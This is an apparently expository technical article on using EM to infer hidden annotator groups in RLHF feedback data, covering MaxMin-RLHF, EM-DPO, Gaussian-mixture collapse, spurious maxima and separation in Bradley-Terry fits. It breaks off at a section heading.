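# Collapsed groups in EM fits of hidden annotator types from AI feedback data

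## Inferring hidden annotator groups with EM

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human annotators' judgements of its answers. A developer fits a reward model, which gives any answer a score, to those judgements, and then trains the language model to write answers that score well. Most reward models treat all annotators as if they shared one set of preferences. Researchers who want to drop that assumption look for hidden groups, usually by fitting a mixture model, in which each annotator belongs to one of K unobserved groups with its own preferences. The standard fitting method is the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin named in 1977. It needs only the judgements and a value for K. Some of these fits collapse, meaning that one group matches a few ratings, choices or annotators exactly and carries no information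 about anyone else.

### What feedback data look like

Most feedback consists of ratings or choices. In a rating, an annotator scores a single answer, say from 0 to 100. In a choice, the annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Given a prompt about who the South African president is, the annotator preferred an answer that named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source over one that read "Jacob Zuma". Developers rely heavily on choices because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Some datasets instead contain rankings of three or more answers.

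Unlike choices, ratings depend on how each annotator uses the scale. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on calibrating reward models, points out that annotators use the 0–100 scale differently. A model fitted to the pooled scores describes an average rater who matches no actual one. A mixture fitted to raw scores may therefore separate generous raters from strict ones, even when both like exactly the same answers.

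Annotator identifiers also matter, because they let everything one person chose count together as evidence about that person's group. Without them, each label stands alone, and a single choice between two answers is very weak evidence. Two groups with exactly opposite tastes can even produce the same 50–50 split as a population with no tastes at all. The number of labels per person varies widely, from five to 32 in the simulated studies described below.

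### One reward model for a divided population

Reward models for choices nearly always rest on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to the reward of every answer changes no probability. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. The probability of the observed choices, as a function of the rewards, is called the likelihood.

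The formula treats disagreement between annotators as uncertainty within each one. If 73% of choices favour answer A, the fitted difference is 1, whether every annotator leans mildly towards A or 73% of them always choose A and the rest always choose B. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows, with two types of user, that this can give a positive reward to an answer whose average utility is negative. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 unit of utility from an answer, compared with an alternative worth 0, and the other 30% lose 10 units. Average utility is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. But the first type picks the answer 73% of the time and the second type almost never does, so the answer wins 51% of the comparisons and a single reward model gives it a small positive reward. Raising the loss from 10 units to 1,000 would barely change that reward, because people can only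 reject the answer, however much they dislike it.

Whether that counts as an error depends on what the reward model is for. A majority does prefer the answer, so a developer who wanted majority rule might be content. Aouad and colleagues measure against average utility, which assumes that utility can be compared between people.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured the same problem more crudely, using simulated annotators, in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They had GPT-4 play two groups of users with different preferences and trained one reward model on the mixed choices. With equal numbers in each group, the reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's held-back choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, it predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than a coin toss.

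For rewards that are linear in some features of the answer, Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the distance between the pooled reward parameters and a group's own. With two groups, the bound is d(1 − s) / 4D, where d is the distance between the two groups' choice probabilities, s is the group's fraction of the population, and D is a cap on the size of the features. The bound grows as the group shrinks, and more data do not lower it.

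### The mixture likelihood

A mixture model replaces the single reward function with K of them. The part of the fitted model that stands for one group is a component. Component k has a reward function rₖ and a share sₖ, the fraction of annotators that the model gives to the group, and the shares add up to 1. If annotator i has made several choices, numbered j, the log-likelihood of the whole dataset is

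log L = Σᵢ log [ Σₖ sₖ · Πⱼ σ( rₖ(winnerᵢⱼ) − rₖ(loserᵢⱼ) ) ].

In the formula, the σ term is the Bradley-Terry probability that an annotator in group k makes a given choice. The product multiplies these probabilities over all of the annotator's choices. The inner sum averages the products over the groups, weighted by each group's share, because the annotator's group is unknown. The outer sum adds the logarithms of these averages over all annotators.

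Placing the product inside the sum over groups assumes that each person stays in one group throughout. Without annotator identifiers, the product has only one factor, and the model sorts individual choices into groups instead of people.

Inferring hidden groups with EM is not specific to language models. *Latent Preference Bandits* (2025) credits Vigneau and colleagues with showing in 1999 that EM can fit Bradley-Terry models with hidden groups.

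### One round of EM by hand

The likelihood is hard to maximize directly because fitting the groups' rewards depends on knowing which annotators belong to each group, and inferring membership depends on knowing the rewards. EM therefore alternates between the two. In the E-step, it holds the groups' shares and rewards fixed and computes each annotator's probability of belonging to each group. These probabilities are called responsibilities. In the M-step, it holds the responsibilities fixed and refits the shares and rewards, weighting each annotator's contribution to a group by the corresponding responsibility.

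Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cleo, each compare a detailed answer with a brief one on ten prompts. Ana picks the detailed answer nine times, Ben six times and Cleo twice. For simplicity, each group has a single parameter, the reward of a detailed answer minus that of a brief one. EM starts with two groups of equal shares. The reward difference is +0.41 in group 1 and −0.41 in group 2, so their members pick the detailed answer with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 respectively.

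For the E-step, consider Ben. Under group 1 the probability of his ten choices is 0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴ = 0.00119, and under group 2 it is 0.4⁶ × 0.6⁴ = 0.00053. The shares are equal and cancel, so his responsibility for group 1 is 0.00119 / (0.00119 + 0.00053) = 0.69. The same calculation for all three gives:

| Annotator | Detailed answer chosen | Responsibility, group 1 | Responsibility, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
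| Ana | 9 of 10 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Ben | 6 of 10 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Cleo | 2 of 10 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The M-step first updates the share of group 1 to the average of its column, 0.58, which leaves 0.42 for group 2. Each group's new probability of picking the detailed answer is a weighted fraction of the choices. For group 1 it is (0.96 × 9 + 0.69 × 6 + 0.08 × 2) divided by ten times the sum of the weights, or 0.75. For group 2 it is 0.32. The groups are now further apart in reward, with group 1 rising from +0.41 to +1.09 and group 2 falling from −0.41 to −0.76. After a second E-step with these values, the responsibilities of group 1 are 0.999 for Ana, 0.81 for Ben and 0.003 for Cleo.

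Over this one round, the log-likelihood rises from −19.75 to −18.35. EM guarantees that no round lowers the total likelihood, but the likelihood of one person's choices can still fall. Here the new parameters describe Ana and Cleo better, but the probability of Ben's choices under the model has dropped by about two fifths.

EM is not guaranteed to find the best solution. If both groups had started with the same reward, every responsibility would equal the group's share, both groups would move to the pooled average (17 detailed choices out of 30), and no later round would separate them. The log-likelihood would stay at −20.53, well below what the unequal start reached after one round. This is a saddle point, where EM stops even though moving in some direction would still raise the likelihood. EM can also stop at a local maximum that is lower than the highest one. Because the result depends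 on the starting point, analysts usually run EM from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

EM also does not guarantee a meaningful solution. It returns the K groups the analyst asks for even if tastes in the population vary continuously. Ben may belong to group 1, or his tastes may fall somewhere between Ana's and Cleo's.

When a language model replaces the single number, even the guarantee that the likelihood will not fall weakens. The M-step is then a training run that stops after a fixed number of updates. The likelihood still cannot fall if that run improves the weighted fit on the full data, but a run on small random batches may not improve that fit.

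### Hard assignment in MaxMin-RLHF

Some methods use hard assignment, which skips the responsibilities and places each annotator wholly in the best-fitting group. In the example, it puts Ana and Ben in group 1 and Cleo in group 2. It treats Ben's 0.69 responsibility for group 1 as 1, so only Cleo's labels count towards group 2. The refitted probabilities are 0.75 and 0.20, compared with 0.75 and 0.32 from the M-step above. When each person has only five or ten labels, hard assignment ignores the uncertainty about who belongs in which group and makes the groups look further apart than the evidence warrants. The difference hardly matters with hundreds of labels per person, because the responsibilities are then close to 0 or 1 anyway.

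MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, works this way. The algorithm starts from one pretrained reward model per group. Its E-step gives each annotator to the reward model under which the product of the Bradley-Terry probabilities of that person's choices is largest. Its M-step retrains each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it, and the two steps repeat until the fit settles. (A further stage trains one language model with an eye to the worst-off group.)

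Chakraborty and colleagues call this an EM algorithm, but its assignment rule omits the groups' shares, so it treats a group of three annotators the same as a group of 3,000. Ben's choices are 2.25 times as probable under group 1 as under group 2, so hard assignment without shares puts him in group 1. If group 1 held only 10% of the population, the full formula would divide those odds by nine and give him a responsibility of 0.2 for group 1. The hard version maximizes the probability of everyone's choices when each annotator is placed in the group that makes their choices most probable, which is different from the mixture likelihood. As long as the retraining is exact, no round can lower that probability.

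The method works on clean data. Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 60 simulated users from two equal-sized groups and fitted two reward models. After the fourth round, every user was in the right group. This was an easy case, since GPT-4 simulated both groups from contrasting instructions and the algorithm received the true number of groups.

Aouad and colleagues later ran the same algorithm on a less tidy population. They took 200 "digital twins", each a persona that a language model plays based on a real person's answers to a long survey, and drew 4,000 simulated users from them with five choices each. They then measured how well the fit recovered the population's average preferences, not whether it found the right groups. Two groups did better than a single reward model, but three and five groups did worse than two. Aouad and colleagues suggest that each group may have had fewer users to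 learn from, or that EM may have settled on a spurious solution, but their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### EM-DPO

EM-DPO keeps the shares and the responsibilities. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) introduced the method, and Chidambaram and colleagues presented it at AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, in May 2026. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on choices without fitting a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's implicit reward is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the model before training. The trained model is called a policy, and EM-DPO trains one policy per group.

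The E-step works as in the worked example, using the policies' implicit rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula. The M-step sets each group's share to its average responsibility across annotators, then runs DPO once for each group, weighting each annotator's choices by that annotator's responsibility for the group. The algorithm starts with K copies of the same language model and equal shares. With only that start, the first E-step could not distinguish between annotators, as with the two identical groups above. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore sort annotators into K sets before the first round, using a standard clustering method called K-means.

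Their main test with realistic opinions uses GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national polling results on politics, religion and economics. Each simulated annotator is from Britain (15% of them), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) or Pakistan (35%), and answers poll questions at random with that country's frequencies. Asked about using the army against drug traffickers, a Mexican annotator has an 84% chance of supporting it and a 13% chance of opposing it, and otherwise declines to answer. The rejected answer is drawn at random from the other options. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of every question, and the test questions use different wordings from the training questions. There were 1,500 training annotators with 32 questions each, for a total of 48,000 choices, and 400 test annotators. Chidambaram and colleagues fitted four groups in five rounds of EM, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model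 Mistral 7B.

They compared EM-DPO with a single DPO model for everyone, separate DPO models trained on K-means clusters, and DPO models trained on the true country labels. Accuracy is the percentage of a country's choices that a policy predicts correctly. The margin is the average implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

| Method | Britain: accuracy (margin) | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
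|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 68.1 (0.61) | 73.2 (1.14) | 75.4 (1.19) | 75.4 (1.19) |
| K-means, then DPO | 70.2 (0.75) | 71.8 (1.23) | 74.7 (1.31) | 76.5 (1.16) |
| EM-DPO | 71.0 (0.85) | 71.5 (1.47) | 74.7 (1.56) | 76.7 (1.62) |
| DPO on true countries | 70.3 (0.73) | 74.0 (1.30) | 73.8 (1.23) | 77.9 (1.18) |

EM-DPO has the largest margins in all four countries, larger even than those of the models trained on true labels. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may therefore be finding structure within the countries, but the accuracies give this reading much less support. Compared with the single model, EM-DPO gains 2.9 points in Britain, the smallest group, and 1.3 in Pakistan, but loses 1.7 in Indonesia and 0.7 in Mexico. The average gain is about half a point. The published settings list 256 evaluation examples, and if each accuracy rests on that many, its sampling error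 alone is nearly three points. Since accuracy barely changes, the larger margins show only that the policies are more confident.

With this scoring rule, we also can't tell whether all four groups are real. For each country, Chidambaram and colleagues report whichever of the four policies has the highest margin there, so they don't have to match groups to countries. But a policy that is best for no country never appears in the results, so three good groups and one empty one could produce the same table as four good groups.

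*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts both methods to a harder test, as baselines for its own mixture model. The data were rankings of four answers by one of four criteria, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the task was to recover the criterion behind each ranking. MaxMin-RLHF classified 27.2% of the rankings correctly and EM-DPO 26.9%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Both methods had to classify each ranking separately, without many labels from one person to draw on, so the result does not carry over to annotators with long records. It does show that a mixture fit can run to completion and return four components that barely correspond to the four real criteria.

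Chidambaram and colleagues discuss several limitations of EM-DPO. They write that EM is sensitive to initialization and may converge to saddle points, and that its convergence and stability with large language models still need to be studied. They suggest that initializing from annotators' demographics, or from a language model's guess at the groups, might be more robust than using K-means. They concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, so any fixed number of groups is an approximation.

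Better starting values can help EM reach a higher likelihood, but even the fit with the highest likelihood may contain a group that describes almost no annotators.

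## How a group collapses when the data are scores or embeddings

Some searches for hidden groups start from numbers that summarize each annotator rather than individual choices. The number may be an average rating, a harshness score (how far someone's ratings fall below other people's ratings of the same answers) or the fraction of texts the annotator flagged. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorts English-language annotators into groups of 75, 224 and 49, who answered yes for 22%, 44% and 64% of texts on average. Other researchers let a model learn the numbers. In *Modeling and Analyzing Scorer Preferences in Short-Answer Math Questions*, Zhang, Heffernan and Lan (2023) trained a model to predict how 203 teachers would grade students' answers. The model learned an embedding for each teacher, a list of 768 numbers that reflects the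 teacher's grading habits. The researchers then fitted a mixture of six groups to the embeddings.

The usual mixture for such data is a Gaussian mixture, in which each component is a bell curve with its own mean μₖ and spread σₖ. (The spread is the standard deviation, and its square is the variance.) The density of the model at a score x is

p(x) = Σₖ sₖ · 1 / (σₖ√(2π)) · e^(−(x − μₖ)² / 2σₖ²),

and the likelihood is the product of these densities over all annotators. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. The bell curve is about 0.4/σₖ high at its centre, so halving the spread doubles the height, and the height has no upper limit.

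### A likelihood with no maximum

Suppose seven annotators have harshness scores of −1.2, −0.7, −0.3, 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.0, and an analyst fits two groups. Centre component 1 on the score 3.0 and give it a share of 1/7. Component 2 covers the other six scores, with a mean of −0.13 and a spread of 0.69. Now shrink the spread of component 1 and leave everything else alone:

| Spread of component 1 | Log-likelihood of the score 3.0 | Log-likelihood of the other six | Total |
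|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.86 | −7.20 | −10.07 |
| 0.1 | −0.56 | −7.25 | −7.81 |
| 0.01 | 1.74 | −7.25 | −5.51 |
| 0.001 | 4.04 | −7.25 | −3.21 |

Each time the spread of component 1 shrinks by another factor of ten, the log-likelihood of the score 3.0 rises by log 10, or 2.30. The log-likelihoods of the other six scores barely fall, because component 2 still covers them. The best single bell curve for all seven scores has a total log-likelihood of −11.61, while the two-group total is about +220 at a spread of 10^(−100) and keeps rising as the spread shrinks. In this singular solution, the variance of one component goes to zero and the likelihood goes to infinity.

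This calculation doesn't depend on 3.0 being an outlier. Component 1 could be centered on 0.1 or any other score, so the likelihood becomes infinite in at least seven places. This can happen even when the component's share is tiny. Cutting the share from 1/7 to 1/7,000 lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, but three tenfold reductions in the component's standard deviation make up the loss.

A single Gaussian behaves differently because it has to cover all seven scores. Centred on 3.0 with a spread of 1, it gives them a log-likelihood of −37. With a spread of 0.1, the log-likelihood falls to −3,080 because the other six scores lie at least 21 spreads from the centre. Bishop's machine-learning textbook, quoted in *Questions about Machine Learning* (Seong, 2025), gives the same explanation, that the densities at the other points go to zero exponentially fast and reduce the whole product. A single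 Gaussian could shrink without lowering the likelihood only if all seven scores were identical. Two components that must share one spread are protected from collapse for a similar reason, as long as the data contain at least three different scores. K-means, the method used for the 75, 224 and 49 annotators above, has no spread to shrink, although it can still put a lone outlier in its own cluster.

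In *Mixture Densities, Maximum Likelihood and the EM Algorithm*, Redner and Walker (1984) call this "perhaps the most notorious mixture problem" with an unbounded likelihood and credit Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956) with noticing it. In *Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Normal Mixture Distributions*, Ridolfi and Idier (2002) prove that, for one-dimensional data, the likelihood grows without bound only as a component's center approaches a data point and its spread shrinks to zero. Statisticians therefore look for a good local maximum instead of the highest value. Redner and Walker define the maximum-likelihood estimate as the largest local maximum and give conditions under which one local maximum lies close to the true parameters in a large enough sample.

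Keeping the EM run with the highest likelihood can therefore be a mistake here, because if even one run out of twenty collapses far enough, that run will be the one kept.

### How EM reaches zero spread

In a Gaussian mixture, the M-step sets each component's mean to the responsibility-weighted average of the scores, and its variance to the average squared distance from that mean, with the same weights. A score's effect on a component's variance therefore depends on how much responsibility the component has for it.

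In the first row of the table, EM starts with component 1 centred on 3.0 with a spread of 1. This start does not look extreme, and component 1 is the wider of the two. In the first E-step, component 1's responsibility is 0.9997 for the score 3.0, 0.037 for 0.9, and below 0.006 for each of the others. The M-step then gives it a spread of 0.45. Its responsibility for 0.9 falls to 0.00005, and the next M-step cuts the spread to 0.014. By the third round, the score 0.9 is almost 150 spreads from the component's centre. The component's responsibility for it is now too small for a computer to store in the usual format, so the computed spread is exactly zero and the next E-step has to divide by it.

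Biernacki and Chrétien (2003), in *Degeneracy in the maximum likelihood estimation of univariate Gaussian mixtures with EM*, proved that this is general. Singular solutions have a domain of attraction, meaning that EM moves towards them from anywhere close enough, and convergence is extremely fast. The talk *Pitfalls in Mixtures from the Clustering Angle* (Biernacki, Castellan and colleagues, 2016) gives the rate. If the variance of the collapsing component is v, then after one more round it is at most

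(α / v) · e^(−β / v)

for some positive constants α and β. With both constants set to 1 for illustration, a variance of 0.1 would drop to at most 0.00045 in one round and below 10^(−900) in the next.

EM can be slow when it is far from the singular solution. Biernacki and colleagues show a run that started from large variances and took 82 rounds to collapse, with the dramatic changes coming near the end. An analyst who stopped such a run at round 50 could easily report the fit as an ordinary one. Biernacki and Chrétien use the speed of the final stage to defend the common practice of abandoning a collapsing run and restarting from random values.

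Archambeau, Lee and Verleysen (2003), in *On Convergence Problems of the EM Algorithm for Finite Gaussian Mixtures*, trace collapses to outliers and repeated values, and explain both by isolation. An outlier such as 3.0 is far from all other points, so the nearest component has almost all the responsibility for it and almost none for the others. A repeated value is isolated in a relative sense, because its copies together outweigh the neighbouring points and pull a component's mean towards them. If the component then shrinks even slightly, its responsibility for the neighbours falls and it shrinks further, a process Archambeau and colleagues compare to a snowball.

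They tested this with 300 simulated two-dimensional points and five components. One component collapsed at round 21 when the data included an outlier, and at round 29 when one ordinary point was repeated 15 times. In the outlier run, the likelihood curve levelled off at about the value the other four components could have reached alone, which Archambeau and colleagues describe as a stable local maximum. In the run with repeats, the curve settled and then rose sharply. The likelihood was heading for infinity in both runs, and the curves differ mostly because of scale. In two dimensions, making a round component ten times narrower adds 4.6 to the log-likelihood of one point but 69 to that of 15 copies. The plotted values run from −1,300 to −700, so the rise from a single outlier would be hard to see.

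Collapse can be rare when the starting values are sensible. Ridolfi and Idier simulated 400 datasets of 50 points from two equal groups, took starting values from each dataset's histogram, and saw three collapses. Chen and Tan (2008), in *Inference for Multivariate Normal Mixtures*, ran EM 10,000 times per setting on two-dimensional data and found that collapses became more frequent as the two groups' means moved further apart. One possible reason is that a component starting in the empty space between two distant groups may pick up only a stray point. This is a problem for research on annotators because researchers most hope to find sharply different groups.

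### Embeddings and other data in several dimensions

When each annotator has several numbers, a component has a covariance matrix instead of a single variance. The matrix describes how widely the component spreads in each direction. If the component has no width in some direction, the matrix is singular and the component's density there is infinite.

In two dimensions, say harshness and average length of written comments, a component can collapse onto a line as well as onto a point. Two annotators always lie on a line, so a component that holds only two can become infinitely thin across that line. Three annotators who don't lie on one line prevent this. A component in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 annotators to avoid collapsing.

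Biernacki and colleagues show how this rule follows from the likelihood. Multiplying out the product over annotators gives one term for each way of dividing the annotators among the groups. Terms in which every group has at least d + 1 members stay finite (with probability 1, for continuous data). The likelihood can become infinite only through terms in which some group has between one and d members. Counting members is not enough when values repeat, because 15 annotators with identical numbers do no more to prevent a collapse than one annotator would.

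According to *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (2016), the likelihood diverges when a component's covariance matrix is close to singular and its mean lines up with a data point along the thinnest direction. The mean need not match any annotator's data point in the other directions, and the component can have any width in them. A component squeezed onto a diagonal line can have an ordinary spread in both harshness and comment length, so checking the two spreads separately would miss the collapse. The check should instead use the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance along the thinnest direction. *Degeneracy of the EM algorithm for the MLE of multivariate Gaussian mixtures* (Ingrassia and Rocci, 2011) extends Biernacki and Chrétien's result to several dimensions and shows that this eigenvalue goes to zero exponentially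 fast near a collapse.

With an unrestricted covariance matrix, each component needs d + 1 annotators, so 768-dimensional embeddings require 769 per component and at least 4,614 for six components. Zhang and colleagues had 203 teachers, too few for even one. Fitting six groups to data of this shape is possible only if the analyst restricts the matrix, stabilizes it or first reduces the number of dimensions. One common restriction ignores correlations between coordinates. Each component then needs only two annotators who differ in every coordinate, so the fit runs but can still produce a group of two.

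*High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) states that EM's covariance update becomes singular when the number of dimensions, d, is at least the sum of the component's responsibilities. This condition is exact if every responsibility is 0 or 1. If a component has partial responsibility for many annotators, the matrix can remain nonsingular with a smaller sum, unless the whole dataset has fewer than d + 1 people. In simulations with ten components, *Penalized maximum likelihood for multivariate Gaussian mixture* (2001) found that collapse was more common with more dimensions and less common with more data.

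Missing values make collapse more likely, and tables of annotators' ratings have many because few people rate the same answers. Biernacki and colleagues used a dataset of 106 breast tissue samples with nine measurements each, deleted 10% of the values at random, and fitted four components. One component held 14 samples, more than the rule requires, but collapsed because fewer than nine of them were complete. With 30% of the values missing, every fit collapsed.

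Missing values also change how fast a group collapses. If a single Gaussian has one observed score and nine missing ones, EM fills in the missing scores using the current variance, so each round multiplies the variance by about 0.9. The variance takes about 22 rounds to shrink tenfold. The log-likelihood rises by a small, steady amount each round, which an analyst could mistake for slow progress towards a good fit.

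### Whole-number ratings

Ratings on a short scale are almost all repeated values. Suppose 100 annotators rate one answer from 1 to 5, and 30 of them give it a 4. If an analyst fits a Gaussian mixture to these ratings, a component centred on 4 gains 30 × 2.30 = 69 units of log-likelihood each time its standard deviation shrinks tenfold. The result is a singular solution in which the collapsed component has a 30% share. Such a component can therefore look like a substantial group, although it shows only that some people chose the same number.

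Real scores can be even more concentrated. The teachers in Zhang and colleagues' data graded from 0 to 4, with an average of 3.15 and a standard deviation of 1.42, so more than 60% of the grades must have been 4. Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem at this stage because their grading model treats the five grades as categories and gives each one a probability.

Treating ratings as discrete keeps the likelihood from becoming infinite because a probability, unlike a density, cannot exceed 1. Each rating adds at most log 1 = 0 to the log-likelihood, so the total cannot exceed 0. To keep the bell curves, an analyst can treat a rating of 4 as an unseen value between 3.5 and 4.5 and use the area under the curve over that interval instead of its height. Once a component fits inside the interval, that area is practically 1, so narrowing the component further adds almost nothing to the likelihood.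 For yes/no ratings, Carreira-Perpiñán and Renals show in *Practical Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Multivariate Bernoulli Distributions* that EM is guaranteed to converge to a proper maximum-likelihood estimate.

A group can still collapse when the likelihood is finite. Biernacki (2007) proved in *Degeneracy in the Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Univariate Gaussian Mixtures* that with intervals of this kind, the best possible fit may still contain a component with zero spread inside one interval. Biernacki and colleagues give an example with butterfly wings measured to the nearest millimetre. The collapsed fit has a log-likelihood of −57.86, compared with −62.24 for the ordinary one, so an analyst comparing likelihoods would choose the collapsed fit.

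Near a collapsed solution, EM speeds up with continuous scores but moves extremely slowly with intervals. The variance is still shrinking towards zero when standard software stops, because successive rounds look almost identical. The analyst then gets a small positive variance that reflects only when the program stopped.

Whether EM moves towards the collapsed solution depends largely on the neighbouring ratings. EM tends to move towards collapse if the closest interval is empty or nearly empty, and away from it if that interval is well filled. Annotators who favour round numbers on a 0–100 scale would therefore make collapse more likely, because they would give many ratings of 70 and hardly any of 69 or 71. A coarser scale may not prevent collapse. In simulations with 10 to 40 points, EM collapsed more often with intervals than with the exact values, and wider intervals led to more collapses.

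### Spurious maxima

Some components stop shrinking before their variance reaches zero, but they are hardly more informative than those that reach it. *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* describes these spurious maxima as local maxima with a high likelihood but little practical use, in which some components have a much smaller variance and share than the rest. They typically arise when two or more scores lie close together by chance. The component can't shrink to zero without losing at least one of those scores, so it settles at a width that just covers them.

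*Maximum Likelihood Estimates for Gaussian Mixtures Are Transcendental* (Améndola, Drton and Sturmfels, 2015) uses EM to fit two components to 14 numbers in seven close pairs: 1 and 1.2, 2 and 2.2, and so on up to 7 and 7.2. Each run started with one component on a different pair, and that component stayed there. In each of the seven solutions, it has a spread of about 0.1 and a share of 7% to 13%, while the other component covers the remaining numbers. If the numbers were annotators' average ratings, each solution would pick out a different pair of people as a minority with its own standards, even though the pairs differ only in their position in the sequence.

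These solutions are hard to reject by likelihood. All seven have log-likelihoods between −29.29 and −27.29, higher than the −29.59 of a single Gaussian fitted to all 14 numbers. The two highest values belong to the pairs at the ends of the row. Adding more pairs adds more solutions, and Améndola and colleagues prove that the number of solutions has no upper limit, even with two components.

A singular solution can often be detected because it causes a division by zero or a variance that the software rejects. EM converges normally to a spurious maximum, with all parameters finite, so no such error appears. A lower limit on the spread, the usual defence against singular solutions, would also not exclude any of these seven fits unless the analyst set it above 0.1.

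## How a group collapses when the data are choices between answers

Choices, like whole-number ratings, have probabilities instead of densities, so the likelihood cannot go to infinity when a group collapses. The collapse produces a boundary solution instead of a singular one. One component predicts the choices of its few members with probability 1, and its reward differences grow without limit.

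Suppose a fourth annotator, Dan, joins Ana, Ben and Cleo and picks the detailed answer on all ten prompts. If a component has only Dan to fit and its reward difference is d, the log-likelihood of Dan's choices is −10 × log(1 + e^(−d)):

| Reward difference d | Probability of the detailed answer | Log-likelihood of Dan's ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | −3.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.49 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.07 |
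| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.0005 |

Every increase in d raises the log-likelihood, so no finite value maximizes it. But raising d beyond 5 can add only 0.07 in total, whereas a Gaussian component adds 2.30 every time its spread shrinks tenfold.

In practice, training stops at a finite difference d. When a developer fits the reward by gradient steps, the slope shrinks roughly as e^(−d), so each further unit of d multiplies the total number of steps by about 2.7. Whether the software reports a difference of 6 or 12 depends on the learning rate and the stopping rule, so the reported value does not measure how strongly Dan prefers detail. Someone who picks the detailed answer 90% of the time, a true difference of 2.2, would still pick it ten times out of ten in about a third of such samples.

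### Separation

Statisticians know this problem from logistic regression, which predicts a yes/no outcome from a list of features x. The probability of a yes is σ(β·x), where β is a list of weights. A reward model that is linear in some features f of an answer has the same form, since the probability of a choice is σ(β·(f(winner) − f(loser))). Each comparison is therefore one observation, and its features are the differences between the two answers' features.

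Separation occurs when some β gives the winner a higher reward than the loser in every comparison. UCLA's *What is complete or quasi-complete separation in logistic/probit regression* quotes Albert and Anderson's 1984 definition, that "there is a vector α that correctly allocates all observations to their group", where "group" means the yes outcomes or the no outcomes. Multiplying such a β by ten makes every reward difference ten times as large without changing its sign, which moves the predicted probability of every observed choice closer to 1. The likelihood therefore has no maximum at any finite β. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) credits Albert and Anderson with the converse as well, that all the estimates are finite if the data are not separated.

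A milder form, quasi-complete separation, affects only some of the weights. For example, a group's members might always prefer an answer with sources to one without, but disagree with each other when both answers have sources or neither does. The weight on sources then grows without limit, while the other weights settle at ordinary values. Such a group is harder to spot because the average fitted probability of its members' choices stays well below 1.

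Complete separation is impossible if two members of a group choose differently on the same pair of answers, because no β can fit both choices. Groups of two or more therefore have some protection when annotators judge overlapping sets of pairs. A group of one has no such protection if that person sees each pair only once.

### Wins and losses that connect all the answers

When every answer has its own free reward, the condition for finite estimates is simpler. However the answers are split into two sets, at least one answer in each set must have beaten an answer in the other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes this condition to Ford (1957).

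The simplest violation occurs when an answer wins all its comparisons, so its estimated reward goes to infinity. But the condition can also fail when every answer has lost at least once. Suppose answers A and B have each beaten the other, C and D have done the same, and A and B win every comparison with C and D. The estimated reward differences within each pair are finite, but the gap between the two pairs is infinite.

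A perfectly consistent annotator violates Ford's condition. If someone judges all 45 pairs among ten answers according to a single ranking, their top answer beats all the others, and a component containing only that person must have some infinite reward differences. The whole dataset can easily satisfy the condition while the comparisons of one small group fail it, so a pooled reward model that trains without trouble does not guarantee that the components of a mixture will too.

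In most feedback on language models, an answer appears in only one comparison, which it either wins or loses. If each answer's reward were fitted separately, the rewards would therefore diverge immediately. Reward models avoid this by computing every reward from the text with one shared function, so a choice about one answer also changes the rewards of similar answers. Whether the estimates are finite then depends on the function's features and the number of comparisons it must fit.

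### More features than comparisons

A typical reward model is a language model with a reward head, a final layer that turns the model's internal features of an answer into one number. If the head has d features and a group has made n comparisons, fitting all the choices means finding d weights that satisfy n conditions. When n is no larger than d and the feature differences are linearly independent, such weights always exist, because we can solve for weights that make each chosen answer score exactly 1 more than the rejected one. This is true whatever the annotators chose, so fitting all their choices is no evidence that they have anything in common.

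The limit is about twice as high. In *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) describe a result by Cover for outcomes unrelated to the features. As d and n grow, the probability of separation goes to 1 if d/n is above 1/2, and to 0 if it is below. A head with d features can therefore usually fit nearly 2d coin tosses without an error. Real choices are more predictable than coin tosses, so separation is possible with even more comparisons.

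Mistral 7B, the model in the EM-DPO experiment, has 4,096 features in its last layer. A linear head on those features could exactly fit about 8,000 random choices, or all the choices of about 160 annotators who made 50 each. Methods that retrain the whole language model for every group have far more parameters than a linear head. A model can therefore exactly fit groups much larger than one or two people, as long as few of their members judged the same pairs.

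### How EM reaches the boundary

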